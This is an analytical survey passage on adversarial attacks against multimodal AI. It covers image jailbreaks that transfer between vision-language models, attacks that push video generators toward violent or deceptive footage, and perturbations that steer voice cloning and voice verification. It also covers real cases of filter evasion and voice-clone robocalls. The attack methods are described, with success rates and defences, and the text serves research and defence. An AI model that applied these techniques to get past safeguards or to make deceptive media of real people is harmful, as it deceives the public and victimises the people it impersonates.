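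Newer results show that image jailbreaks can transfer between open models, which overturns the broad impression that they don't. UltraBreak used only one surrogate and worked on models from several families. But when Cui and colleagues removed their constraints on the image, the attack succeeded on 63.3% of requests to the surrogate and 2.3% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from the same family. So the 2024 finding that images don't transfer still holds for the plain method that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

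The evidence that these attacks work on commercial models is weaker. UltraBreak's gain was about 12 percentage points on small models, and Jailbreak Connectivity used information about its targets that the 2024 attacks didn't have. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Cui and colleagues found that their images generally transferred less well to larger models. The newer studies also haven't shown that one image can make a leading commercial model comply with many harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues built a single image that worked on 34 of 40 new requests to Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5, but they reported this test only for open models.

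The exception for close relatives has held up well. AudioHijack's attacks on commercial voice agents also depended on closely related open models.

### Model updates and product filters

A model update can make a jailbreak image less effective. In the 2024 study, an image built on an early version of a model scored 87.5% on that version but about 40% after the model had trained for three times as long. The later version scored about 30% without an attack. The classifiers in Jailbreak Connectivity would presumably also need retraining after an update that changed what the target refuses. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 by the time Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6.

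Attacks on perception should depend less on any particular version, because the attacker builds them on general-purpose encoders without querying the target. Updates may still help for a while. M-Attack, a predecessor of O-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, according to the title of its paper. In tests by Nie and colleagues, it reached 29.1% on GPT-5.4, although the two studies may not have measured success in the same way. The protection didn't last, because O-Attack then raised the rate on GPT-5.4 to 77.2% with the same three encoders.

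Finished products can also differ from the models researchers test. Nie and colleagues reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and some of their targets were light versions of larger models. A consumer app may compress uploaded images, screen requests and answers, or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious images. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests partly because they feared being blacklisted by providers. Compression alone may not stop these attacks, since Zhang and colleagues report that Jailbreak Connectivity's images still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.

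Filters on a model's answers are likely to help more against jailbreaks than against false perception. A filter can detect and block instructions for writing malware without examining the picture that elicited them. But if an altered photograph of a butterfly makes a model describe a man asleep with his cats, nothing in the answer looks harmful, so the filter would let it through.

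## How can an image make a video generator produce deceptive footage?

The attacks described so far make a model write or speak, but an image-to-video generator produces footage, and its starting picture affects how the clip looks and what happens in it. An attacker can draw marks on the picture that the generator follows as instructions, edit the picture and the prompt together, or tamper with the signal that controls motion. Most tests of these attacks have measured whether they produce violent, sexual or otherwise offensive clips. False news footage is a different problem, because a leading commercial generator has made it when simply asked.

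### From a still picture to a clip

Inside the generator, a network removes noise from a compressed version of the clip a little at a time, guided by the picture and the prompt. If $z_k$ is the clip with $k$ steps left, $I$ the picture and $T$ the text, each step has roughly the form

$$z_{k-1}=z_k-\eta_k\,N(z_k,I,T,k),$$

where $N$ is the network's estimate of the noise and $\eta_k$ sets how much of it to remove. After the last step, a decoder turns $z_0$ into ordinary frames.

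Both the picture and the text influence every step. The network also processes the frames together, which helps keep a face or a room consistent throughout the clip. The picture mostly determines who and what appears, and the text mostly determines what happens, but these roles overlap. A raised foot in the picture suggests walking, and a prompt can add a car that the picture doesn't show.

*CtrlAttack* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to feed a picture into a video generator. Some generators attach the compressed picture to the noisy frames, and others let the frames draw on the picture's features through attention. Stable Video Diffusion, a widely used open generator, takes only a picture as input, so it has to infer all the motion from it.

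Text can affect some frames more than others. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *T2V-OptJail*, studied generators that start from text alone, and measured how strongly each frame draws on each word. If $A_{t,i}$ is the share of frame $t$'s attention that goes to word $i$, then for some frames a small set of words $S_t$ takes nearly all of it:

$$\sum_{i\in S_t}A_{t,i}\approx 1 .$$

A single phrase can therefore determine what happens in part of a clip.

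Harmful requests to turn an image into a video are hard to filter because the harmful event may appear only in the frames that the generator adds. A picture of a man with a baseball bat breaks no rule, and neither does a request to continue the scene. A filter that checks the picture and the prompt separately can approve both and miss that together they could produce a video of an assault.

### Marks that act as instructions

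Some video generators follow marks drawn on the starting picture, such as an arrow that shows where a ball should go. These marks give ordinary users precise control, but an attacker can also use an arrow to make a person in the picture throw a punch. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks, VVA-Bench, and a defence against them.

VVA-Bench contains 452 attacks. In 367 of them, the attacker marks a single picture with movement arrows, emojis, lines that set a body's pose, rough sketches for the generator to fill in, or marks that steer the camera. The other 85 use two pictures, one from before a harmful event and one from after it, and the generator produces the footage in between. The researchers also made 45 harmless requests with the same kinds of marks to measure over-refusal.

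The tests covered four commercial generators: Wan 2.7 from Alibaba, Kling 2.6 from Kuaishou, Hailuo 2.3 from MiniMax and Veo 3.1 from Google DeepMind. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with and without the defence, and the percentage of harmless requests refused with the defence in place.

| Generator | No defence | With VPA-Guard | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
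| Wan 2.7 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 13.3 |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6 | 61.2 | 8.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2 | 44.9 | 13.3 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8 | 42.2 | 15.6 |

These rates overstate how often the generators made harmful footage. An AI judge scored each result from 0 to 5, where 0 meant a refusal, 1 a safe clip, 2 a borderline clip and 3 or more a clear violation. The camera attacks had a success rate of 87.2% and an average score of 1.59. If every success had scored at least 2, the average would have been at least 1.74, so some successes must have been clips that the judge rated safe. The success rate seems to be roughly the share of requests that the generator didn't refuse, so the 100% for Wan 2.7 mainly shows that it refused nothing.

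Across the whole benchmark, the clips the generators made scored about 2.4 on average, between borderline and moderately harmful. The judge's scores are least reliable for video, where their correlation with three human experts' scores was 0.55, compared with 0.95 for the harmfulness of the typed prompts.

Sun and colleagues also report a harm score that combines the harmfulness of the clip and its inputs. It ranges from 4.79 for Veo 3.1 to 7.30 for Wan 2.7. But the formula adds a large bonus for any clip made from inputs that average above 3. A clip rated safe adds about 5.7 to the total if the judge gave its picture 2, its prompt 4 and the two together 4. A moderately harmful clip adds only about 3.0 if those input scores were 1, 3 and 3. The harm score therefore also depends heavily on whether the generator refused.

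It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the marks. The attacks are meant to hide the harmful intent in the picture, but the judge gave the typed prompts an average harm score of 3.0, the level of a clear violation, and the pictures 1.7. The judge had access to the picture and the harm category when scoring each prompt, which may have raised the prompt scores.

In a smaller test, Sun and colleagues reworded the prompts. The success rate across five generators was 30.7% with direct wording and 50.0% with indirect wording. The rate for Veo 3.1 averaged 15% over the two versions, far below its 74.8% in the main test, so the success rate depended heavily on the choice of requests and perhaps on how the researchers scored the results.

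VPA-Guard compares each picture and prompt with a library of 42 known attacks. It gives the generator a short explanation of how each of the closest matches works, along with an instruction to refuse if the picture and text together imply harm. If a harmful clip still gets through, another model analyses the attack and adds it to the library.

The defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 88.9% to 49.6%, a drop of 39 percentage points, or about 44% of the original rate (the paper describes the 44% as an absolute reduction). The harm score fell by 73%, so many of the worst clips disappeared. The defence worked poorly against camera marks, and their success rate against Veo 3.1 rose from 67.6% to 73.5%. The library was chosen to cover every kind of attack and harm in the benchmark, so unfamiliar attacks may get through more often until the library includes them.

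### Editing the picture and the prompt together

*RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates an attack on both the starting picture and the text prompt. One AI model picks a general strategy for the picture, and another writes a matching prompt and editing instruction. An image editor then makes the change, which is meant to be hard to notice, and the target generator produces a clip. If a judge model rates the clip safe, the attack edits the picture again and tries a new prompt. The system also records its successes and uses them to devise new strategies.

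The researchers attacked four open generators: Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX, Wan2.2 and DynamiCrafter. Three vision-language models, Qwen-VL, LLaVA-Next and Gemma 3, served as judges. For comparison, the researchers adapted three text-based jailbreaks for image generators. One set of tests started from 200 ordinary captioned photographs from COCO, and another used requests from MM-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark. The table gives the percentage success rate, averaged over the four generators and three judges.

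| Attack | Ordinary photographs | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 21.8 | 83.0 |
| DACA | 27.1 | 82.8 |
| PGJ | 36.8 | 83.7 |
| RunawayEvil | 87.6 | 92.7 |

RunawayEvil outperforms older attacks by about 51 percentage points on ordinary photographs but by only 9 on the safety benchmark. An attack on an ordinary photograph has to add the harmful content, such as an explosion in a skiing scene. The safety benchmark already contains risky requests, and the older attacks succeeded on most of them without altering the picture.

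In experiments on Wan2.2 and DynamiCrafter, changing both the text and the image worked better than changing either alone. Changing only the text succeeded 51.2% of the time, and changing only the image succeeded 47.8% of the time. Changing both succeeded 79.7% of the time without coordination and 87.2% with it. Feedback mattered more than coordination, since ten rounds without feedback reached only 67.3%.

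These figures may be inflated because the attack keeps going until the judge rates a clip unsafe, so it can exploit that judge's mistakes as well as the generator's weaknesses. Ratings also varied widely between judges. On Wan2.2, the success rate of the DACA attacks was 11% according to Qwen-VL and 41% according to LLaVA-Next.

All four generators tested in the paper are open models that people can run on their own computers, although the paper calls some of them commercial. Such models may have no filters to bypass. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to add filters to an earlier version of Open-Sora before they could test jailbreaks on it. The results are therefore better evidence of how to steer a generator towards harmful content than of how to get past a commercial service's safeguards.

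### Changing how things move

Some image-to-video generators also accept a path for an object to follow, usually as a box whose position changes from frame to frame. CtrlAttack makes small changes to this control signal and leaves the pixels of the picture alone. If $\tau_t$ is the requested position in frame $t$, the attacker adds up a series of small pushes $v_s$:

$$\tilde{\tau}_t=\tau_t+\sum_{s\le t}v_s .$$

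A push of one pixel per frame moves the object ten pixels off course after ten frames, with no sudden jump. In the white-box version, the attacker uses a similar gradual shift to disturb the generator's internal features. In the black-box version, the attacker changes only the path, watches the resulting clips and keeps the changes that move the object furthest from where it should be.

Xu and colleagues tested 100 videos on each of four open systems. The white-box attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time, and the black-box attack 81% to 89%. But an attack counted as successful if the object strayed even slightly further from the requested path than it did without the attack. The average distance from the path rose by only 19% to 32% in the white-box tests and 9% to 13% in the black-box tests.

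The attack worked much better when the changes were smooth from one frame to the next. When the researchers changed each frame independently on one system, the white-box success rate fell from 92% to 35% and the black-box rate from 85% to 22%.

None of the attacks aimed to produce harmful content. A user who wants different motion can draw a different path, so the threat comes mainly from someone who can tamper with another person's request. Altered motion could change a clip's apparent meaning, for example by making a car swerve, but the experiments measured only how far the motion strayed from the drawn path. Researchers have also added protective perturbations to photographs so that generators can't animate them properly.

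### Attacks through text alone

An attacker can also jailbreak a video generator without an image. In T2V-OptJail, a language model repeatedly rewrites a blocked prompt to find a version that passes the filter, keeps the original meaning and produces the forbidden content in as many frames as possible. Liu and colleagues tested it with 700 prompts on Open-Sora 1.1 and on early commercial versions of Pika, Luma and Kling. Human raters judged 36% to 69% of the attempts successful, 7 to 10 percentage points more than for the existing benchmark prompts.

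These generators are all old now, but the study is unusual because it reports misinformation and public figures separately from other harms. The table gives the percentage of attacks that human raters judged successful in four of the study's 14 categories.

| Category | Pika | Luma | Kling | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 38 | 12 | 14 | 56 |
| Violence | 74 | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| Public figures | 98 | 28 | 56 | 88 |
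| Misinformation | 76 | 84 | 42 | 76 |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 68.7 |

Misinformation attacks succeeded more often than average on every generator, and pornography attacks succeeded less often. Luma allowed 12% of the pornography attacks and 84% of the misinformation attacks. The filters seem to have blocked sexual content much better than false claims.

### Harmful footage and deceptive footage

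Attacks that use pictures have been tested mainly on content that is offensive whether or not anyone believes it. VVA-Bench covers violence, violations of privacy and rights, self-harm and gory scenes, animal abuse, child abuse, sexual content and discrimination, but has no category for false news. The privacy category includes impersonation, but most of the benchmark's pictures are AI-generated, so the results are weak evidence about footage of real people. RunawayEvil's judges decided only whether a clip was safe or unsafe, and its published examples include explosions, hidden weapons and monsters.

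A filter can detect blood or nudity in a clip's frames, but deception is harder to recognise from the clip itself. A clip of an official tearing up ballots may look no different from a scene in a film, and it becomes deceptive when someone presents it as a record of a real event. To block it, a service would have to know that the event didn't happen, or recognise the person and know that they hadn't consented.

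A violent clip can also be deceptive, for instance if it shows a real politician attacking someone. The benchmarks don't separate such cases, so their success rates don't measure how often the generated footage is deceptive.

### False footage on plain request

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 as a free app in September 2025. Two weeks later, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested it with 20 false news stories that had recently spread (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). The analysts typed each claim as a simple statement and reworded it up to twice if Sora refused. Sora made videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and for 16 (80%) in all. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. Others showed the supposed events directly, including a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and US immigration officers detaining a toddler.

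The 80% figure comes from only 20 claims, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 58% to 92%. The analysts left out six recent claims about named public officials because OpenAI had said that Sora would decline to depict public figures, so the figure applies to false events with unnamed people. That protection mostly held in separate checks. Requests for videos of Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed. One request produced a lookalike of Volodymyr Zelensky, but it failed when the analysts repeated it several days later.

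Other generators besides Sora have this problem. According to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 text prompts to four video generators, which produced antisemitic or extremist videos in at least 40% of the tests. Some videos showed conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks as if they were real, but the study measured hateful content more than false news.

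Newer tests of still images gave similar results. NewsGuard found that Google's Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30 of the false claims it tested from late 2025 on the first attempt. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated 80% of the false claims tested about candidates in the US midterm elections. The same month, in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated earlier tests on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, and found that only one company had made real safety improvements.

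Chatbots were more careful in conversation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's research from February to August 2026. So when a model corrects a false claim in text, that is poor evidence that an image generator will refuse to illustrate it.

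A false still like these can be the starting frame of a false clip. Someone could make the picture with one service and animate it with another, which would receive only an ordinary-looking photograph and a request for movement. The still-image tests didn't include the animation step, so they don't measure how often it would work.

### What an adversarial input adds

An adversarial input can add little when a false event involves no named person. Sora 2 produced videos for 55% of NewsGuard's 20 false claims on the first attempt and 80% after simple rewording. It refused the other four, so even a perfect attack would have raised the success rate by only 20 percentage points. Someone who wants a fake news report has little reason to optimise an image, because a typed prompt usually works.

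An attack could add more where a service refuses requests, as Sora did for public figures. A photograph could help because it identifies a person without naming them in the prompt, so a filter for names won't catch it. Services can also check for faces, and OpenAI told NewsGuard that it applied extra safeguards when users uploaded their own likeness. To measure what an adversarial picture adds, researchers would need to have a commercial generator make the same false scenes from photographs of consenting people, with and without the attack, and count how many clips viewers recognised as showing the person photographed. None of the three picture-to-video studies did this.

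Open generators further reduce the need for such an attack, because anyone who can run a model without filters on their own computer can animate a stranger's photograph with an ordinary prompt. An adversarial input is useful mainly to someone who needs a commercial service, perhaps because its footage is more convincing or because they lack the hardware to run a good open model.

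## How can a recording make a voice system mimic a chosen person?

An attacker can alter one person's recording so that a voice-cloning system reads a text in a voice closer to a chosen target's. The attack nearly always works on the part of the system that represents the speaker, but it has a weaker effect on the generated speech. Anyone with a recording of the target can usually clone the voice directly, so the attack matters only in special cases.

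### Who speaks and what is said

If $x$ is the recording, $T$ the text, $E$ the speaker encoder and $G$ the text-to-speech component, the system first computes a speaker embedding $e$ and then the speech $s$:

$$e=E(x),\qquad s=G(e,T).$$

An attacker who alters the recording changes only $e$ and can still type any text. Voice conversion, a related method, takes the words from a second recording instead of typed text. The system keeps what the speaker in that recording said and changes the voice to the target's (*De-AntiFake*, 2025).

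The encoder learns from many recordings labelled by speaker. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, so the encoder can also represent a voice it was not trained on. Modern systems can therefore clone a new speaker without further training. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) reports that three seconds of audio can be enough.

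To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, researchers usually measure the angle between them with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

### Moving one embedding towards another

The attacker starts with a recording $x$ of one person and a recording $y$ of the target. In simplified form, the attack looks for

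$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Li and colleagues ran white-box attacks of this kind on two cloning systems, one with a conventional text-to-speech component and one built on a language model. They made 2,560 altered recordings with projected gradient descent and 2,560 with a similar method based on Adam, a standard optimiser. Measured by the encoder alone, projected gradient descent succeeded every time on both systems, and the Adam method succeeded 99.5% of the time on the first and 99.2% on the second.

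In the conventional system, the recordings altered by projected gradient descent had an average similarity of 0.959 to the target speaker and 0.074 to the original speaker. These values correspond to angles of about 16 and 86 degrees, so their embeddings had moved almost all the way from the original voice to the target's.

The perturbations may have been audible. Li and colleagues let each sample change by up to 5% of the recording's peak, a fairly large limit that they chose to save computing time. For a recording at full volume, this is 50 times the largest change that listeners failed to hear in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer search with a lower limit would make the change harder to notice, but they don't report a listening test.

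### What the system then produces

The table gives the average similarity between the generated speech and each speaker. The altered recordings come from projected gradient descent.

| System and input | Similarity to original speaker | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, ordinary recording | 0.370 | −0.001 |
| Conventional, altered recording | 0.023 | 0.311 |
| Language model, ordinary recording | 0.568 | 0.190 |
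| Language model, altered recording | 0.201 | 0.377 |

Even an ordinary clone scores far below 1, because the text-to-speech component doesn't reproduce a voice perfectly. In the conventional system, an ordinary clone scored 0.370 against its source, so the altered recording's 0.311 is close to the best the attacker could expect. The language-model system reproduces voices better, with an ordinary clone scoring 0.568, but the altered recording reached only 0.377.

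The result for the language-model system is weaker than it first looks, because two unrelated voices already score 0.190 there. If ordinary clones of the targets would have scored about as well as ordinary clones of the original speakers, the attack closed 84% of the gap in score between an unrelated voice and an ordinary clone in the conventional system, and 49% in the language-model system.

The attack removed the original voice much more reliably than it produced the target's. In both systems, the generated speech was about as far from the original speaker as an unrelated voice would be. The speech from the language-model system may therefore often sound like neither person. Similarly, in attacks on image encoders, it was much easier to make a model misdescribe a picture than to make it describe a chosen one.

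*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of perturbation to five mainstream cloning systems, but to help a company prove that someone has stolen its model. The company alters a recording of one speaker so that its own model, and any copy of it, produces speech closer to a second speaker's. If a suspect service responds the same way, it is probably running a copy.

The method succeeded on 96.4% of queries on average, but under easier conditions than an impersonator would face. The company has full access to its model and picks two speakers who already sound alike. A query also counts as a success if the generated speech is closer to the second speaker than to the first, even if it isn't very close to either. The false positive rate was 5.8%, partly because the optimisation is designed to make the perturbation fail on other models. The study shows that newer systems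 can be steered this way, but not that an outsider could make a commercial service imitate any chosen person.

### Similarity scores and human listeners

People may perceive a voice differently from how an encoder represents it. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings came from the same person. The recordings were of 100 public figures, and some were clones from a commercial text-to-speech system.

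Listeners judged a voice clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person in 59% of responses. The figure was only 69% for two different real recordings of one person, so the clones did almost as well as real recordings. It was 26% for real recordings of two different people.

An earlier listening study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found higher match rates than *VIPBench*. The median participant matched a clone to the real speaker in 83.3% of trials and two real recordings of the same speaker in 100%, but wrongly matched two similar speakers in 11.1%. The task in *VIPBench* was probably harder, because its listeners also did worse with real recordings.

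Tang and Groh then compared the listeners' answers with the cosine similarities from eleven speech models. The best model explained 61% of the explainable variation in those answers. A model with a 12% error rate at identifying speakers matched the listeners as well as models with error rates below 2%, so an encoder can be excellent at telling speakers apart even if its similarities don't closely match human judgments. A similarity of 0.311 or 0.377 therefore can't show how many people would have mistaken the attacked speech for the target's, and Li and colleagues didn't ask listeners.

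### Two defences and their costs

Li and colleagues also tested two defences. In adversarial training, they made altered recordings, labelled them with the original speaker and trained the encoder further on them. In purification, they used a diffusion model to add random noise to a recording and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The table gives results for the conventional system when attacked with projected gradient descent. The percentages for attack success and recovery of the original speaker come from the encoder. The last column shows how similar the generated speech is to the original speaker.

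| Defence | Attack success | Original speaker recovered | Generated speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Training on Adam attacks | 37.9 | 62.2 | 0.239 |
| Training on projected gradient descent | 4.0 | 96.0 | 0.331 |
| Purification | 2.3 | 84.0 | 0.154 |

Training against the stronger attack protected the encoder from both attacks, but training against the weaker one left it fairly exposed to the stronger. Both kinds of training also made the encoder worse at recognizing speakers in ordinary recordings. Its equal error rate, the error rate when it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often, rose from 0.96% to 4.63% with the stronger attack and to 2.35% with the weaker one. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing, because the text-to-speech component has to be retrained to work with the new encoder.

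Purification needs no retraining, but it often failed to restore the original voice. In about 14% of cases, the encoder placed the purified recording closest to a third speaker. The generated speech had a similarity of 0.154 to the original speaker, less than half that of an ordinary clone. Results were better with the language-model system. The encoder matched the purified recording to the original speaker 92.2% of the time, and the generated speech had a similarity of 0.411, compared with 0.568 for an ordinary clone.

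Stronger purification removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes more of the speaker's voice and damages unaltered recordings. Li and colleagues therefore added a classifier that sends only suspicious recordings for purification. It detected every recording altered with the attacks it had been trained on, but they didn't test it on unfamiliar attacks.

### When a model copies its user by accident

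A conversational voice model can imitate someone even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally replied in a voice like the user's. GPT-4o processes and produces text, images and sound with one network, so the user's voice was part of the input it used to generate its reply.

The card doesn't explain why the imitation happened, but later work shows that such models keep detailed information about who is speaking. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) tried to identify users from the hidden states of two other conversational models. The equal error rate was 6.4% for Moshi and 28.5% for SALM-Duplex (guessing would give 50%). A model could use this information when it generates speech, though the study measured only identification, not imitation.

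OpenAI trained GPT-4o to answer in a few preset voices recorded with actors. It also added a classifier that compares the model's speech with the selected preset voice during the conversation and cuts off the output if they don't match. The check doesn't depend on what caused the voice to change, so it could also stop a deliberate attempt to make the model imitate someone.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice. In English, 4% of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96), compared with 5% in other languages (0.95). False alarms would probably make up a larger share of all alarms in everyday use, because accidental imitation was rare. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier could end more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

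Developers published much less about this problem in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), from July, lists impersonation and altered audio among the subjects its testers explored. It describes voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default", apparently meaning that the models behaved acceptably before OpenAI added protections against those risks. The card gives no figures for imitation and doesn't mention the 2024 voice classifier, but it says that software checks the model's output during a conversation.

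Google DeepMind's March model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), reports no test of voice imitation and refers readers to an earlier model's card for risks. The company's August card for its live translation model, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), warns that the model may change its output voice after a long pause or get stuck on one voice when several people speak quickly. These are problems with voice consistency, and the card doesn't say whether the model ever copies a person by mistake.

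A model's voice can also drift slowly during a conversation. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), the similarity between a cloned voice and its source fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over a long exchange. A service that wants to keep a model in an approved voice therefore has to check the voice throughout the conversation.

### Control of the words

An attacker who controls the voice may still need a system that will speak the chosen words. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents HARMGEN, a set of five attacks meant to make commercial speech systems read out hateful or abusive text. The attacks hide the harmful text from safety checks or supply part of it as audio, but they don't change whose voice comes out.

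Two conventional text-to-speech systems read out every harmful sentence without any attack. Systems built on large audio-language models did refuse. GPT-4o-mini-audio, for example, refused 87% of attempts to make it read out a set of hateful English comments. Each of the five commercial systems tested read out all of the hate speech under at least one of the five attacks. Checking the text that a system generates alongside its speech caught between 57% and 93% of the attacks.

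A fake recording of a politician needs the right voice and the right words, but the words may be ordinary. A filter for abusive language would not catch "I took the money", for example. This kind of deception requires control of the voice, and an attack like HARMGEN adds little to it. Anonymous hate speech can use any voice, so an attack like HARMGEN matters more there than control of the voice.

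### Why not simply clone the voice?

The attack that Li and colleagues describe requires a recording of the target to obtain the target's embedding. Ordinary cloning requires only that same recording. Judging by the scores for ordinary clones, submitting it unaltered would probably produce a closer match, so most impersonators have little reason to do the extra work of altering someone else's recording.

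Ordinary cloning also needs only a short recording. Rakt (2026) reports in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes* that ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 needs 10 seconds of audio. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS needs 30 seconds, and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 60 seconds. Openly published models can clone voices too, and a user who runs one privately doesn't have to follow a company's rules.

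Those rules vary widely. Google asks for a spoken statement of consent and checks that it matches the voice in the sample. OpenAI does the same with a fixed sentence, and offers cloning from recordings only to approved customers. Microsoft also requires approval and a recorded statement. By contrast, *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, makes instant clones for any user who states that the speaker has agreed. Its developers acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse of these clones. For its higher-quality clones, the speaker has to read a text live, and the system compares that voice with the one in the recording.

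#### When the attack would matter

To pass a consent check, an attacker could record the required sentence in their own voice and perturb the recording so that the system's encoder matched it to a sample of the target's voice. This is only an inference from the encoder results, as none of these studies attacked a company's consent check. The attacker wouldn't know which encoder the company used, so the perturbation would have to transfer from another encoder, and the company might use other tests as well. An attacker would also have little reason to try this unless they wanted something that an open model couldn't offer, such as better speech.

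A service might instead block certain people's voices, or its developers might try to remove a speaker from the model. An altered recording could sound to a human reviewer like an unknown volunteer and still produce speech closer to a blocked person's. This could get past a block that relied on human listeners or a sufficiently different encoder, but not one that compared embeddings from the same encoder, because the attack works by making the recording's embedding resemble the target's.

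A third party could also tamper with a recording before its owner uploads it. A narrator cloning their own voice might then get speech that sounds like someone else, which could embarrass or even incriminate them. People can also use this technique on their own recordings, as a "protective perturbation" to disrupt later cloning.

The clearest advantage over ordinary cloning comes when the attacker has no recording of the target. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that verify a customer's identity by voice. Some of these systems return a similarity score as well as a decision, and an attacker may be able to read the score even when the app shows only "accepted" or "rejected". Each score measures how close a submitted voice is to the customer's stored embedding, so several scores help the attacker locate that embedding.

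Earlier attacks that relied only on scores needed at least 10,000 queries and searched through the raw sound, which has a huge number of values to adjust. Hwang and colleagues trained a network to turn speaker embeddings back into speech, so they could search the much smaller space of embeddings. Their best method succeeded up to 91.65% of the time with 50 queries.

The attack counted as successful if the verification system accepted the speech, and a person who knew the customer might not recognise the voice. It therefore threatens accounts protected by voice, but is weaker evidence that attackers could deceive the public. For an attacker who does have a recording, ordinary cloning may be enough to get into accounts as well, since Tang and Groh expect a bank's speaker check trained only on speaker labels to accept many clones as the customer.

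## Are adversarial inputs used outside the laboratory?

Researchers have successfully attacked live products with optimised images and recordings, but the best-documented cases of harm from 2024 to early 2026 involved simpler methods. People stole access to a restricted service, cloned voices with ordinary software or typed plain requests into a tool that fulfilled them. The court filings, government alerts and incident databases on these cases report no hostile use of an optimised image or recording. Attackers may not have needed one, or such attacks may have gone unnoticed.

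### Stolen access to an image generator

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was generating prohibited images with its customers' API keys, the secret codes that let software use an online service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four people, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network the company calls Storm-2139. Some members built the tools and others sold access to them. The users made the images, which often showed celebrities in sexual situations without their consent.

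According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the group stole keys from several customers and used them to reach DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Its software let users type prompts into a simple form instead of writing code. The software also reported when the service rejected a prompt, which Microsoft says helped the group learn to get around the content filter. Users made thousands of harmful images, and the software could remove the metadata that marked them as AI-generated.

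These are allegations in a civil lawsuit, but they are unusually specific about the method. Wording chosen to get past a filter is an adversarial input in the broad sense Goodfellow preferred. However, Microsoft describes no optimised image or recording. The group's tool generated pictures from text, so its users had no input image to alter.

### Cloned voices of officials

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of potential voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes how the call was made, based on emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible. Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, who used ElevenLabs' software to make two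 recordings and sent them back a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls that displayed a false number.

The acquaintance said the recordings took about 20 minutes to make, and Kramer put his total cost at $500, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. That is about five cents a call. This was ordinary voice cloning, and nothing in the FCC's account suggests that anyone altered a recording to fool the software. The deception also relied on a false phone number. In his *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), Starks also blamed a phone company that had vouched for the number at the highest level of verification.

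Less evidence is available about how impostors made the voices in a longer campaign against US officials and their contacts. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes text messages and AI-generated voice messages that seemed to come from senior officials. The impostors quickly moved the conversation to an encrypted app, then asked for login codes, copies of passports, money or introductions to other people. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) reports a similar impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state.

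The FBI hasn't said which tools the impostors used. Ordinary voice cloning would probably have been enough, since anyone can find recordings of senior officials, but nothing in the alerts rules out a more elaborate method.

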